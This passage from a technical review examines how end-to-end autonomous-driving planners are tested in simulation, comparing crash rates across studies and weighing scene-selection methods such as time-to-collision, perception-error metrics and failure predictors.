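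The same applies to rarer and more dangerous faults. Cruise estimated that its post-collision fault could cause a serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet the size of Waymo's today would have between two and 20 such events a year. Shared software also makes repair much faster, because a single update can remove the fault from every car.

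## Learned planners in simulated tests

In a simulator, the researcher chooses how far away a hazard is when it comes into view, so a test can show directly whether a learned planner fails where gentle braking would be enough. Crash reports don't record that distance. Most of the experiments below date from 2026, and nearly all test end-to-end planners built by research groups.

### A stationary vehicle four seconds ahead

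In *NeuroNCAP*, Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024) built a set of tests that several later studies reuse. They took 14 recorded drives of about 20 seconds each from nuScenes, a public collection of city driving, and trained a neural network to generate the images the cameras would have recorded from other positions. The planner receives these images and returns a path, a simulated car follows the path for a moment, and the network generates the next images. For each test, they removed the moving traffic and put back one vehicle, which was stationary in the simulated car's lane, driving toward it in that lane, or crossing from the side. The test began about four seconds before the two vehicles would collide if neither changed speed or direction.

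When the other vehicle is stationary, the required deceleration at the start is the car's speed divided by twice the time-to-collision (TTC). At a TTC of 4 s, a car travelling at 10 m/s needs to brake at 1.25 m/s², and it would need 3 m/s² only at 24 m/s (86 km/h). Nearly every such scene in a city is therefore kinematically benign. A TTC of 4 s is also above every threshold in Westhofen's catalogue, so a developer filtering by either metric would have discarded the scene.

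Two end-to-end planners, UniAD (from 2023) and VAD, hit the stationary vehicle in 87.8% and 96.2% of runs. Ljungbergh and colleagues compared them with a simple rule that keeps the speed constant and brakes if a detected object is less than two seconds ahead and within 2 m of the car's centre line. Using UniAD's own detections, the rule crashed in 9.6% of runs. Even braking this late, a car travelling at 10 m/s can stop in time with a gentle deceleration of 2.5 m/s². TTC therefore worked well as an alarm during the drive, although choosing tests by TTC would have left this scene out.

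These figures are for the planners alone. UniAD normally has a correction step that moves its planned path away from where it predicts other vehicles will be, and with that step it hit the stationary vehicle in 34.8% of runs. The correction sometimes made matters worse by steering the car into the other vehicle and speeding it up just before impact. A commercial system may have much stronger safeguards, such as Waymo's separate layer that checks every path, so the rates for a planner alone are weak evidence of how a complete product would perform.

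Poor images don't seem to explain the crashes, because UniAD's detection score was almost the same on the original recordings (0.490) and the drawn versions (0.489). The tests can't include pedestrians or rain, because the drawing method can't handle them.

### The same time-to-collision, different crash rates

Newer planners can be much better at avoiding stationary vehicles. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) ran the NeuroNCAP tests on DiffusionDrive, a planner from 2025. It hit the stationary vehicle in 6.8% of runs, the oncoming one in 57% and the crossing one in 50%.

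All three types of test begin with a TTC of about 4 s, yet the crash rate varies more than eightfold. Required deceleration doesn't explain the difference in crash rate between stationary and crossing vehicles either. At 10 m/s, stopping short of the crossing vehicle's path takes 1.25 m/s², the same as stopping behind a parked car. Sensible drivers don't brake for every crossing car 40 m away, but a driver who waits until the car is 20 m away needs only 2.5 m/s².

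The oncoming vehicle is a harder case because braking alone cannot prevent the collision, so the car has to steer. The formula for required deceleration does not show this. With both vehicles at 10 m/s and 80 m apart, it gives 20² / (2 × 80) = 2.5 m/s², which looks mild. But that rate would avoid contact only if the car kept accelerating backward after stopping, until it was reversing at 10 m/s.

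The planner also affects which type of test is harder. Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026), in *CriticalScenes*, tested UniAD and another planner, SparseDrive, in the same 2,000 runs. UniAD hit crossing vehicles more than twice as often as stationary ones, while SparseDrive hit stationary ones more often. The table includes these results and those from two other papers. Bartoccioni, Ramzi and colleagues (2025), in *VaViM and VaVAM*, tested a planner that uses only a front camera, which puts it at a disadvantage with crossing traffic. *ImagiDrive* (2025) lists results for SparseDrive alongside those for its own planner.

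| Planner | Source | Stationary | Oncoming | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, no correction step | Ljungbergh and colleagues | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% |
| UniAD, with correction step | Ljungbergh and colleagues | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% |
| Simple braking rule | Ljungbergh and colleagues | 9.6% | 100% | 100% |
| VaVAM-L | Bartoccioni and colleagues | 41.4% | 56.8% | 75.6% |
| DiffusionDrive | Seyam and colleagues | 6.8% | 57.0% | 50.0% |
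| UniAD | Theocharous and colleagues | 33.1% | 90.2% | 76.8% |
| SparseDrive | Theocharous and colleagues | 56.3% | 69.0% | 32.8% |
| SparseDrive | *ImagiDrive* | 93.4% | 98.4% | 90.0% |

The two rows for SparseDrive differ widely, and Seyam and colleagues obtained a third result. They report an overall crash rate of 28.0%, against 52.7% in *CriticalScenes* and 93.9% in *ImagiDrive*. The gap is even wider in tests with stationary vehicles, for which Seyam and colleagues give a score instead of a crash rate. SparseDrive averaged 4.935 out of 5 in these tests. A run scores 5 without a collision and at most 4 with one, so SparseDrive crashed in at most 6.5% of them.

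Comparisons within one study are therefore more trustworthy than any single crash rate. But even these comparisons rest on few distinct scenes, since 2,000 runs are 20 scenarios, each repeated 100 times with small random changes. A planner can also score well by driving off the road, because it then never meets the other vehicle. Bartoccioni and colleagues accidentally produced one that did this and scored above 4.

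### Why a planner drives into a vehicle it has detected

In these tests, the planners had usually detected the vehicle they hit, whereas most of the earlier examples of benign failures involved a detector that missed something. Seyam and colleagues counted a vehicle as detected if DiffusionDrive's own detections included it at least half the time while it was 5 to 35 m away. By that measure, the planner had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of its collisions. Raising the threshold from half to 70% lowers the figure to 89.3%.

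This suggests that planning is the weak part, but doesn't prove it. The planning part of such a network works from internal features, and the list of detected objects is a separate output, so an object can be on the list and still have little influence on the path. In about 10% of the runs with a stationary vehicle, that vehicle counted as undetected, yet DiffusionDrive avoided it every time.

The most likely explanation is that these planners learn by imitating recorded human drivers. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) lists several shortcuts that earlier research found in them, such as copying the driver's previous action or relying on the car's own current motion. A human approaching a queue has usually started to slow down before the last few seconds, so a planner can match most recordings by continuing what the car is already doing. It then fails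 when a test begins at a steady speed with a parked car ahead. TTC and required deceleration can be the same in this test as in a recording where the driver is already slowing down.

Other results fit this explanation. *ExceptionDrive* (2026) edited hazards into driving scenes and found that some planners kept close to the path they had chosen for the unedited scene and drove into the hazard. Bartoccioni and colleagues found that their planner rarely braked hard or stopped completely, even for a bus standing in the middle of the road. Training on more recordings made it follow the intended route more closely, but its collision rate with oncoming vehicles tended to rise.

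The planners were also trained on very little driving. According to Bartoccioni and colleagues, nuScenes contains 5.5 hours of it. Seyam and colleagues cite an estimate that dangerous interactions make up less than 0.03% of driving time, which would be less than six seconds of nuScenes. A company with millions of miles of recordings can train its planner on far more close calls, so its planner may have these weaknesses to a much lesser degree.

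### Scenes built against one planner

Seyam and colleagues then looked for the scenes in which a particular planner fails. Trying each candidate scene on the real planner would mean drawing six camera views every time, which they estimate would take about 4,300 hours on a graphics processor. They avoided this by working with a cheap copy:

1. They copied the part of the planner that chooses the path and trained a small network to feed it positions and speeds instead of images.
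2. They gave another vehicle in a recorded scene new acceleration and steering, and adjusted these step by step to bring it onto the path that the copy would choose.
3. They spread the search over different contact times and angles of approach, so that it did not keep finding the same attack.
4. They calculated an escape route for the ego vehicle and threw out the 15% of attacks that left no safe way out after a one-second reaction time.
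5. They turned 50 of the remaining scenes into video and trained the real planner to take the escape route.

The search took about 30 hours of processor time per planner, plus 70 hours to make the videos. Before the extra training, SparseDrive collided with the attacking vehicle in 32 of its 50 scenes and DiffusionDrive in 26. The training cut SparseDrive's crash rate in the NeuroNCAP tests from 28.0% to 12.2%, and DiffusionDrive's from 37.5% to 19.2%.

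The benefit carried over only partly when they swapped the scenes.

| Extra training | SparseDrive crash rate | DiffusionDrive crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Scenes built against SparseDrive | 12.2% | 30.8% |
| Scenes built against DiffusionDrive | 15.7% | 19.2% |

SparseDrive kept more than three-quarters of its improvement when it trained on DiffusionDrive's scenes, but DiffusionDrive kept only about a third when it trained on SparseDrive's. The searches also found different weaknesses in the two planners. Attacks on DiffusionDrive were mainly cut-ins and almost never head-on, while those on SparseDrive were spread across cut-ins, head-on approaches and vehicles braking in front.

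A score based only on gaps and speeds gives a scene the same value for every planner, so it can find scenes that are hard for planners in general but cannot rank them correctly for two planners with different weaknesses. The DiffusionDrive results suggest how much choosing scenes for a particular planner can help. Scripted scenes with stationary and oncoming vehicles, paired with the same kind of escape route, reduced its crash rate to 30.8%. Scenes aimed at SparseDrive did no better, while scenes aimed at DiffusionDrive itself reduced it to 19.2%.

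The search still relies on closeness, because it steers the other vehicle towards the ego vehicle and keeps the attacks that come nearest. Unlike an ordinary filter, it uses the path this planner would take instead of the one a human took. Much of the advantage therefore comes from computing a conventional kind of score on the planner's own path. The TTC searches described earlier also do this by running the system under test.

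In *OnCue* (2026), training on generated scenes with hidden road users also helped a second planner, and the gain extended to tests made by other generators. By contrast, Theocharous and colleagues found little benefit for a second planner. Training on the same 100 scenes cut SparseDrive's crash rate from 52.7% to 28.2% but UniAD's only from 66.7% to 65.2%. They had also given SparseDrive a set of new evasive manoeuvres to choose from, which may explain part of the difference. This comparison covers only two planners, so it cannot show which result is more typical. It is also indirect evidence about testing, because it measures how useful the scenes were for training.

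### Recorded drives without a staged hazard

All of these tests stage a threat, so they cannot show how a planner handles the traffic it would normally meet. Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano (2026) come closer in *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking*, which tests their learned planner in simulated reconstructions of 150 recorded drives from a curated set.

In 26% of runs, the first failure was the car hitting something in front of it, typically at about 11 m/s (24 mph). The vehicle ahead was almost stationary in 38% of these collisions, and in 64% the planner's last path before impact included no slowing down. Hiratsuka and colleagues suspect that the planner relied too much on the car's own motion.

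They then added a braking rule built on criticality metrics. It uses a separate camera detector to estimate the gap and closing speed, and brakes when the required deceleration, allowing for a short delay and a 2.5 m margin, exceeds 3 m/s². It also prevents the car from accelerating when TTC is below 3 s. The rule reduced the number of drives with an at-fault collision from 34 to 11 out of 150. Since the rule normally intervenes only once the situation is no longer kinematically benign, the planner must often have driven through a benign phase without reacting, at least where the obstacle had been in view for long enough.

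The benefit may be smaller in other scenes, because Hiratsuka and colleagues tuned the rule on the same 150 drives. When they replayed earlier runs, the rule would have started braking at least a second before impact in 29 of 41 front collisions, but it would also have braked in 19 of 62 runs in which nothing went wrong. In the first set of simulated drives with the rule, another car hit the ego vehicle from behind in 25 drives, up from 15 without it.

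### Leaving the road

The braking rule could not keep cars from drifting off the road. In the first set of 150 drives with the rule, the car left the road in 27 and strayed more than 4 m from the recorded route in another 11. These failures lowered the planner's score nearly twice as much as everything else combined. Most of the cars that left the road drifted off gradually, turning less than 15° in the last three seconds.

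DiffusionDrive has the same weakness. *DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) examines its results on 12,146 samples from the NAVSIM benchmark, in which a planner commits to a path for the next four seconds. DiffusionDrive scored zero on 653 samples (5.4%). In 448 of those, its path left the drivable area, a hazard that metrics based on other road users do not measure.

Sural and Rajkumar reduced the zero scores to 340 by penalising unsafe paths in training and by checking each proposed path against a map. If the planner's first choice looked unsafe, their system tried small changes to its direction, speed and sideways position. The number of paths that left the drivable area fell from 448 to 154. The benchmark's TTC score, the percentage of samples that pass the TTC check, slipped from 94.7 to 94.6, so a developer who watched only that score would have seen no improvement.

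NAVSIM filters out trivial scenes, so the 653 failures are not a random sample of what goes wrong on the road. The filtering leaves an unusually large share of bends and turns, which partly explains the high number of off-road failures.

### Work zones and hidden pedestrians

Sahu, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Safe2Drive*, tested two planners, LEAD and SimLingo, on 100 routes in the CARLA simulator. LEAD uses cameras, lidar and radar, while SimLingo uses only cameras. On a standard set of CARLA routes, LEAD had scored 94.7 out of 100 and SimLingo 85.1. On the new routes, they scored 40.0 and 41.0.

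| Type of route | Routes | LEAD: routes with a collision | SimLingo: routes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work zones | 75 | 36% | 45% |
| Pedestrians crossing unexpectedly | 10 | 70% | 50% |
| Hidden pedestrians and other vulnerable road users | 15 | 60% | 40% |

The work zones contain stationary objects such as barrels, so a car that saw them early enough could usually stop gently. Sahu and colleagues attribute many of the failures to planners that could not work out where the lane now ran, much as Waymo's cars misread closed freeway lanes. However, the routes also have moving traffic, and the published results don't give distances, so we can't tell how many of the collisions a gentle stop would have prevented.

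The pedestrian routes include some critical situations. On one stormy night route, a child ran across the road and was in view of SimLingo's camera for only 0.65 s before the car hit them at 35.9 km/h. If the car had been going at about that speed throughout, it would have needed to brake at 7.7 m/s² to avoid the child, and either metric would have flagged the scene immediately.

LEAD was going more slowly and had the child in view for 1.2 s, but it alternated between braking and accelerating and hit the child at 20.7 km/h. At a steady 20.7 km/h, stopping in time would have required braking at about 2.4 m/s², or 4.1 m/s² after a half-second delay. The same crossing was therefore a borderline case for LEAD, since a scene's criticality depends on how fast the planner arrives.

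Weather also affected collisions in a way that positions and speeds cannot capture. SimLingo hit barriers or other parts of the road layout on 18% of clear-day routes and 48% of stormy-night routes. LEAD did so on 26% of the same routes by day and 21% in the storms, so harder routes alone are unlikely to explain SimLingo's increase. Sahu and colleagues attribute the difference between the two planners to LEAD's lidar and radar.

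The overall scores are nearly equal and don't show these differences. LEAD got stuck on 33 of the 100 routes, and SimLingo on 19. *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025) also found that planners with similar driving scores can fail in different ways. Results for the smaller groups need particular caution because a 70% collision rate on ten routes is only seven collisions, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 93%.

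### Pedestrians on a collision course

In *Controllable and Photorealistic Pedestrian Risky Motion Generation for End-to-End Driving Safety Evaluation*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) present evidence that critical scenes expose failures. They collected 422 scenes of dangerous encounters between vehicles and pedestrians, mostly from online traffic videos, and trained a generator to produce similar ones. When they inserted the generated pedestrians into 88 recorded nuScenes scenes, the mean score of seven end-to-end planners fell from 88.8 to 47.4.

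Every planner lost between 32 and 44 points, although nobody had designed the scenes for a particular planner, which is a good reason to use a common set of critical tests. Most of the encounters were also severe. When Liu and colleagues tested their generator with a standard model of a human driver, the modeled driver had to brake harder than 3 m/s² in 73.5% of cases.

The fall in the score exaggerates how much more often the planners would crash. Their no-collision score dropped by 12.9 points, from 96.9 to 84.0, while route completion dropped by 36.6. Liu and colleagues showed the planners fixed video instead of letting them drive the car, and ended the route the first time a planned path would hit something within half a second. One bad path early on could therefore stop a planner from completing most of its route, even if it would have corrected itself a moment later.

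The overall score also includes TTC, as NAVSIM's does, and the TTC part dropped by 9.5 points. A pedestrian who walks towards the car can lower that part even if the planner avoids a collision, so some of the fall in the overall score comes from how the researchers chose the scenes.

The experiment did not include a benign version of the scene, such as the same pedestrian standing in plain view 60 m ahead, so it is impossible to tell how much of the fall came from the short time available and how much from having a pedestrian in the road. The planners kept to the road almost as well as before, with a drop of only 0.2 points, so these scenes would not have drawn attention to the off-road failures that Sural and Rajkumar found.

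*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) makes a closer comparison by testing planners on the same scenes before and after adding a threat. Adding the threat raised the failure rates of two learned planners by 5 to 15 percentage points, and almost all the extra failures were at-fault collisions with the threatening vehicle. The planners differed greatly when the vehicle ahead braked. In one set of 64 such scenes, Flow Planner failed in 42% and Diffusion Planner (a different system from DiffusionDrive) failed in 11%.

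## Choosing tests by perception errors and by the system's own weaknesses

Time-to-collision (TTC) and required deceleration describe the traffic around the ego vehicle, but not what its detector has missed or which scenes its planner has failed. Developers can use such errors and failures to choose tests instead. Researchers have proposed many rules for doing so, but few have counted the failures a rule finds per test, and even fewer have compared that count with the count for a rule based on gaps and speeds.

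### Braking and steering demanded by a perception error

Most detection benchmarks weight all errors equally, so missing a parked car 50 m away in the next lane lowers a detector's score as much as missing one 10 m straight ahead. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* instead estimates how hard the car would have to brake or steer because of each error.

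A phantom is an object that the detector reports although nothing is there. The metric for phantoms computes the required deceleration in every frame, with the gap shortened by the distance the car closes during a reaction time of 0.3 s:

a = Δv² / (2 × (d − 0.3 s × Δv))

It then multiplies the average by the time the phantom lasts, which gives the speed the car would lose for no reason. In one recording, a detector reported a phantom vehicle just over 20 m ahead for 19 s. Avoiding it never required braking at more than 1.6 m/s², and TTC stayed at 3 s or above, but the calculated speed loss was 7.2 m/s (26 km/h).

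For a missed object, the metric is the hardest braking that would have been needed at any moment during the miss, up to a cap of 10 m/s². Values below 2 m/s² count as safe and values of 4 m/s² or more as critical. A third metric gives the sideways acceleration needed to steer clear. A car that has to move over by Δy in T seconds needs

a = 2Δy / T²

or 0.5 m/s² to gain 1 m in 2 s.

In one scene from the nuScenes recordings, a detector missed the vehicle directly ahead for 38 frames, or about 19 s. The braking score reached the cap of 10 m/s², but the steering score was only about 0.5 m/s², so at the worst moment a gentle lane change would have avoided the vehicle if the next lane was free. The metric does not check whether it was.

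The scores of two vehicles on the opposite side of the road also reached the cap in that scene. The method scores any object that could reach the same place as the ego vehicle within 5 s, and it ignores lanes and kerbs. Of the missed cars with critical braking scores in nuScenes, about 90% stayed more than 1.75 m to one side of the ego vehicle.

This weakens the most striking comparison with TTC. Among 3,237 missed objects that required braking at more than 3 m/s², 42% never had a TTC below 2 s, so a filter with that limit would have skipped them. But many were probably vehicles in other lanes, which the filter would have been right to skip. When the researchers required the predicted outlines of the two vehicles to overlap, the number of missed objects with critical scores fell from 2,946 to 47. The braking score's rank correlation with ordinary required deceleration also rose from 0.30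 to 0.68.

A less obvious weakness of the score is that it depends on how the human driver behaved in the recording. In a second example, a detector missed a vehicle almost straight ahead for 16 s. The braking demand peaked at only 2.4 m/s² and fell to zero as both vehicles came to a stop. The driver had presumably seen the vehicle and slowed down, but a car that relied on this detector might have kept going.

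The same would happen with the trailer across the lane. If the human driver brakes at 1.5 m/s² and stops 2 m short of the trailer, the score never exceeds about 1.6 m/s², so the error counts as safe even if the detector never recognises the trailer. A developer can avoid this by computing the score for an imaginary car that holds its speed, as the NAVSIM filter does.

All three scores also require correct labels. If the labels leave out a chain across a driveway, a detector that misses the chain isn't penalized, and one that finds it is counted as reporting a phantom object. The scores also depend on the matching rule, which counts an object reported 2.1 m from its true position as missed. The paper recommends its scores for finding candidate failures, not for certifying a system. Its experiments didn't run a planner on the errors, so they can't show how many would have caused a crash.

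### Which objects a detector must not miss

A developer who wants to test only the important perception errors first needs a rule for deciding which objects matter. Researchers at the University of Tübingen tested several such rules, called criticality metrics, on DeepAccident, a collection of simulated crashes. *Criticality Metrics for Relevance Classification in Safety Evaluation of Object Detection* (December 2025) checked when each metric flagged the vehicle that the ego vehicle was about to hit in 159 of the crashes. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (September 2026) applied the metrics to all 5.5 million labelled objects in a larger part of the collection.

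In the table, precision is the share of flagged objects that were critical, and recall is the share of critical objects that the rule flagged.

| Rule | Crashes in which it flagged the other vehicle (2025) | Frames in which it did so (2025) | Precision (2026) | Recall (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC, 3 s limit in 2025 | 98% | 32% | 99% | 8% |
| Time-to-accident | 100% | 98% | 8% | 97% |
| SACRED, a set of safe distances for motorways | 100% | 98% | 8% | 80% |
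| Random forest, a learned classifier | Not tested | Not tested | 93% | 94% |

The 2025 study ranked time-to-accident and SACRED among the best rules, but it included only vehicles that collided, so it could not detect false alarms. The 2026 study found that both rules flag far too much. Time-to-accident probably does so because its formula, as printed in the 2025 study, contains speeds but no distance.

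TTC has the opposite problem. It flagged nearly every colliding vehicle, but on average only 1.1 s before the crash with a 1 s limit and 2.6 s before with a 4 s limit. For pedestrians in the 2026 study, its recall was 3%. A new rule that accounts for pedestrians suddenly changing direction raised recall to 45%, with a precision of 96%.

The low recall makes TTC look worse than it is. One of the two labels in the 2026 study requires three existing metrics to agree, including a TTC below 3 s, so TTC with that limit could hardly miss an object with this label. The recall figures must therefore depend mainly on the other label, which marks every object that could conceivably cross the ego vehicle's path. TTC flags predicted collisions, which are a much smaller group.

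The random forest's result is also less impressive than it looks, because the forest mainly had to learn a geometric rule. Its inputs include the position, speed, size and class of each object, and the label comes largely from the same quantities. The researchers also chose the forest's cut-off using the test data.

A developer could use such a rule to keep the scenes in which a detector misses a relevant object. Neither study ran a detector, so the studies don't show how many failures this would find.

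### Listing the conditions that trigger failures

Two international standards from 2022 start from the circumstances that might confuse a system. One of them, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise even when nothing is broken. Engineers list the triggering conditions, such as low sun or spray from a lorry, that could expose the known limits of each sensor and algorithm, then test how the system responds. The standard divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Testing the listed conditions deals with the known hazards, but developers have to explore to find unknown ones, for example by driving on the road or varying scenarios at random.

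ISO 34502 sets out a framework for testing automated driving on motorways and similar roads. It separates three sources of difficulty:

- Perception disturbances, such as glare, a dirty sensor or a vehicle that blocks the view.
- Traffic disturbances, such as a car that cuts in or brakes.
- Vehicle disturbances, such as a gust of wind or a slippery surface.

TTC and required deceleration rank only traffic disturbances. A trailer stopped 150 m ahead in low sun is a mild traffic disturbance but a severe perception disturbance, so a developer who follows the standard has a reason to test it. Sahu and colleagues' experiment in CARLA supports separating the two kinds of disturbance, since the camera-only planner hit barriers and other parts of the road layout far more often in storms than on clear days.

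The developer still has to choose which combinations to test. Twenty traffic situations, 30 sensing conditions and five road surfaces make 3,000 combinations, before anyone varies a speed or a gap. People also have to think of the conditions themselves. Anyone would list low sun, but probably not the combination of conditions behind Waymo's pole collision. The standards describe procedures, not experiments, so they don't report how many failures were found per test.

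### Models that predict which scenes a planner will fail

Developers run thousands of simulations on every new version of a planner, and a model can learn from the results. Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, built such a model at Waymo:

1. They replayed recorded driving with several experimental planners in control of the car.
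2. They marked each replay by whether the planner had caused a collision or a near miss.
3. They turned each recording into two images seen from above, one of the recording car's path and one of the road and everyone else.
4. They trained a network to predict the mark from the images, using 5,600 failures and 80,000 successes.

The network could then score more than five million ten-second recordings without simulating any of them. Bronstein and colleagues tested the scores on a new planner that had not been used in training, and it collided more often in scenes with higher scores. It also left the road and strayed from its route more often in those scenes, although the marks covered only collisions and near misses. Much of what makes a scene difficult therefore carries over from one planner to another.

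They used the scores to choose training data and then tested each planner on 20,000 randomly chosen recordings.

| Training data | Collisions | Any failure |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1.46% | 3.33% |
| A random tenth | 1.50% | 3.28% |
| The easiest tenth | 4.15% | 5.91% |
| The hardest tenth | 1.23% | 3.10% |
| A tenth, with a growing share of hard scenes | 1.25% | 2.92% |

Hard scenes were clearly more useful for training than easy ones. But in the easiest scenes, the planner trained only on the hardest tenth did no better than the random baseline and was especially prone to leaving the road or the route. A developer who trains on difficult scenes therefore has a particular reason to keep some easy ones in the tests.

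The difficulty score is based on past failures, so it can't predict a kind of failure that no earlier planner has had. It can also miss a fault peculiar to one new system, because Bronstein and colleagues trained it on several planners to average out the peculiarities of each. Low sun would not affect the score either, because the images show only positions, movements and road layout. The paper doesn't compare the score with TTC, and it measures the benefit for training, not the number of failures found in testing.

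*Continual Driving Policy Optimization with Closed-Loop Individualized Curricula* (2023) addresses the second problem by treating difficulty as specific to the vehicle. It runs the current system on a random sample of scenarios and trains the predictor on the resulting collisions. This works only for fairly common faults. If a fault affects one scenario in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of containing even one example.

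A developer can also run a test that takes little compute on many scenarios, then use the results to choose which ones to run in a test that takes more. In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026), the first test for driving plays back a nuPlan recording unchanged while the planner proposes paths, and the second is a closed-loop test. With a fixed number of closed-loop tests, the method found a wider variety of failures. But playback keeps the car on the human driver's path, so it may show little sign that a planner would slowly drift off the road.

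Models of past failures can be very accurate when the new tests resemble the old ones. *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025) compared five tools that choose tests for a camera-based driving system. The tests came from 36 sets with 32,580 roads in all. In each set, the tools could learn from the results on 80% of the roads and then chose among the rest.

Random selection chose an average of 88 tests per set, of which 38% failed. The best tool chose 68, of which 80% failed. The tool therefore found about 55 failures, compared with about 33 for random selection, and reduced the simulation time per failure from 156 s to 65 s.

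The roads had no obstacles, which the organisers left for later editions of the competition. TTC would therefore have been infinite on every road and couldn't have ranked the tests. Search programs generated the roads, so the high failure rates don't indicate how often the system would fail in ordinary driving.

### Unfamiliar images and uncertain predictions

A rule can look for signs that a network may be unreliable on a given input, rather than learn from failures. SelfOracle, a tool that several researchers use for comparison, contains a network trained to compress and reconstruct camera images. This network reconstructs unfamiliar scenes less accurately than familiar ones, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the scene is also unfamiliar to the driving system. Another method is to train several copies of a network from different starting points and measure how much their outputs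 differ. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) examines uncertainty of this general kind as a warning of failures.

Naziri and Stocco (2025) come closest to directly comparing such a signal with a kinematic rule, in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*. They started from simulated drives in CARLA in which two end-to-end planners, InterFuser and Transfuser, had not failed. They took short clips from each drive and ran each clip four times with small changes, such as a different model of car or a different steering angle for the nearest vehicle. They compared rules for choosing where to cut the clips.

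The paper's own rule, Foresee, selects near misses. It predicts the ego vehicle's path from its speed and rate of turn, and ranks the moments when another road user would cross that path or come close to it. Of the other two rules, one cut clips where SelfOracle's drawing error was largest, and the other cut them at random points. The table gives the average number of collisions over three repetitions, with up to four ten-second clips per drive.

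| Rule for choosing clips | InterFuser, 1,116 tests | Transfuser, 695 tests | Collisions per 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted near misses | 93.7 | 28.3 | 6.7 |
| Unfamiliar images | 65.0 | 23.3 | 4.9 |
| Random | 32.7 | 20.7 | 2.9 |

The near-miss rule found more than twice as many collisions per test as random choice, which is good evidence for kinematic selection. Most of the gain came from InterFuser, and the advantage with Transfuser was very small. The details of the rule also matter. When Naziri and Stocco took nearby road users in order of appearance, they found 30 collisions with InterFuser instead of 94.

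However, the experiment suited the near-miss rule because the changes affected other vehicles and the main tests all took place in sunny weather on one map. An image-based rule might do better when the changes affect light, weather or the appearance of objects.

Naziri and Stocco also cut a clip around every second of every InterFuser drive. This exhaustive search produced 233 collisions, and the near-miss rule found 40% as many. Many of the 233 are probably repeats, because the clips overlap heavily. The near-miss rule found 14.6 collisions per hour of simulation, about four times the exhaustive search's 3.5.

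They then checked whether TTC, distance and relative speed in the original drives could have predicted which encounters would fail. A classifier using these three measures recognised 64% to 86% of the failure-prone encounters in four of the five types of scenario, but only 31% in the fifth, where the car turns right into crossing traffic. At best, 41% of the encounters it flagged were failure-prone. In the right-turn scenario, the small changes turned some apparently safe encounters, in which TTC had never fallen below 30 s, into crashes.

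A near-miss rule can also uncover failures that have little to do with the near miss. Foresee found 30 failures in 144 tests of Apollo, a modular driving system, and 21 of the failures were collisions with fixed objects such as walls and poles. When another car strayed into its lane, Apollo swerved too sharply and began to weave, then hit objects that its perception did not detect reliably.

Measures of unfamiliarity and uncertainty share a serious weakness, which is that they can miss mistakes a system makes with high confidence. The copies of a network usually learn from the same data, so they may all make the same mistake, and their agreement makes the uncertainty look low. For example, a planner that has learned to continue its current motion may drive straight towards a parked car with high confidence. SelfOracle would not flag that scene either, since streets with parked cars are familiar.

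Foresee is not the same as a TTC limit, so even this experiment does not settle the main comparison. A better experiment would use TTC, a perception-based rule and random choice to each select the same number of tests from the same pool. It would need to include easy scenes with unusual objects in the pool and count the distinct faults each method found. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

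### Surprise

Surprise measures compare what an observer expected with what happened. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) applies four of them to traffic recorded by Waymo's cars. If the expectation comes from the system's own prediction model, surprise can reveal some of the confident mistakes that uncertainty misses. For example, Cruise's software predicted that an articulated bus would keep moving, but the bus slowed down. Such a mismatch shows up in the recording a moment later, without anyone having to label it. But if the system never adds a pole to its list of objects, it makes no prediction about the pole that the recording could contradict.

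Few recorded drives contain a real surprise, so Ding, Veer and colleagues (2025), in *Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios*, measure how easily one could occur:

S(ξ) = D(F(ξ), F(G(ξ)))

ξ is the recorded scene, and G edits it, for example by changing how the ego vehicle has been driving. F predicts what everyone will do next, and D measures how far the two predictions differ. If a braking ego vehicle would make the cars around it behave very differently from an accelerating one, the scene has a high surprise potential.

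Ding and colleagues asked five people to compare 1,000 pairs of scenes each and choose the more interactive scene in each pair. They trained a model on these choices and used it to rank the whole test set. The best version of surprise potential correlated with this ranking at about 0.83, while simple rules, including TTC and distance, stayed below 0.3.

TTC was never meant to measure interactivity, though, and a planner won't necessarily fail in an interactive scene. Ding and colleagues tested two planners and found that their average TTC fell as surprise potential rose. This links the two metrics, but it doesn't show that choosing scenes by surprise potential finds more failures.

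The formula also misses obstacles that stay the same however the ego vehicle drives, such as a closed gate or a parked trailer. They add nothing to the score, so a quiet street with a chain across it would rank near the bottom.

### Variety and random choice

A rule that finds many failures may be finding the same failure repeatedly. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) tests a search that first looks for conflicts and then tries to turn them into collisions, and compares it with two earlier tools, AV-Fuzzer and MOSAT, on a straight road.

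| Average result | Conflict-guided search | AV-Fuzzer | MOSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of collision found | 11 | 5 | 9 |
| Steps to the first collision | 12 | 13 | 7 |
| Steps per collision | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Steps to find all its types | 1,045 | 699 | 802 |

The conflict-guided search and AV-Fuzzer did equally well on collisions per step, but the conflict-guided search found more than twice as many types of collision. That variety is useful to a developer who wants to fix faults, because a tenth example of the same fault adds little to the first. MOSAT was the quickest to find a collision, so a developer with time for only a few dozen tests might prefer it.

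Different search methods also find different failures. Naziri and Stocco ran DriveFuzz, an established search tool, on the InterFuser drives, and it found 33 new failures over two rounds. Foresee then found another 31 in the drives where DriveFuzz had found none.

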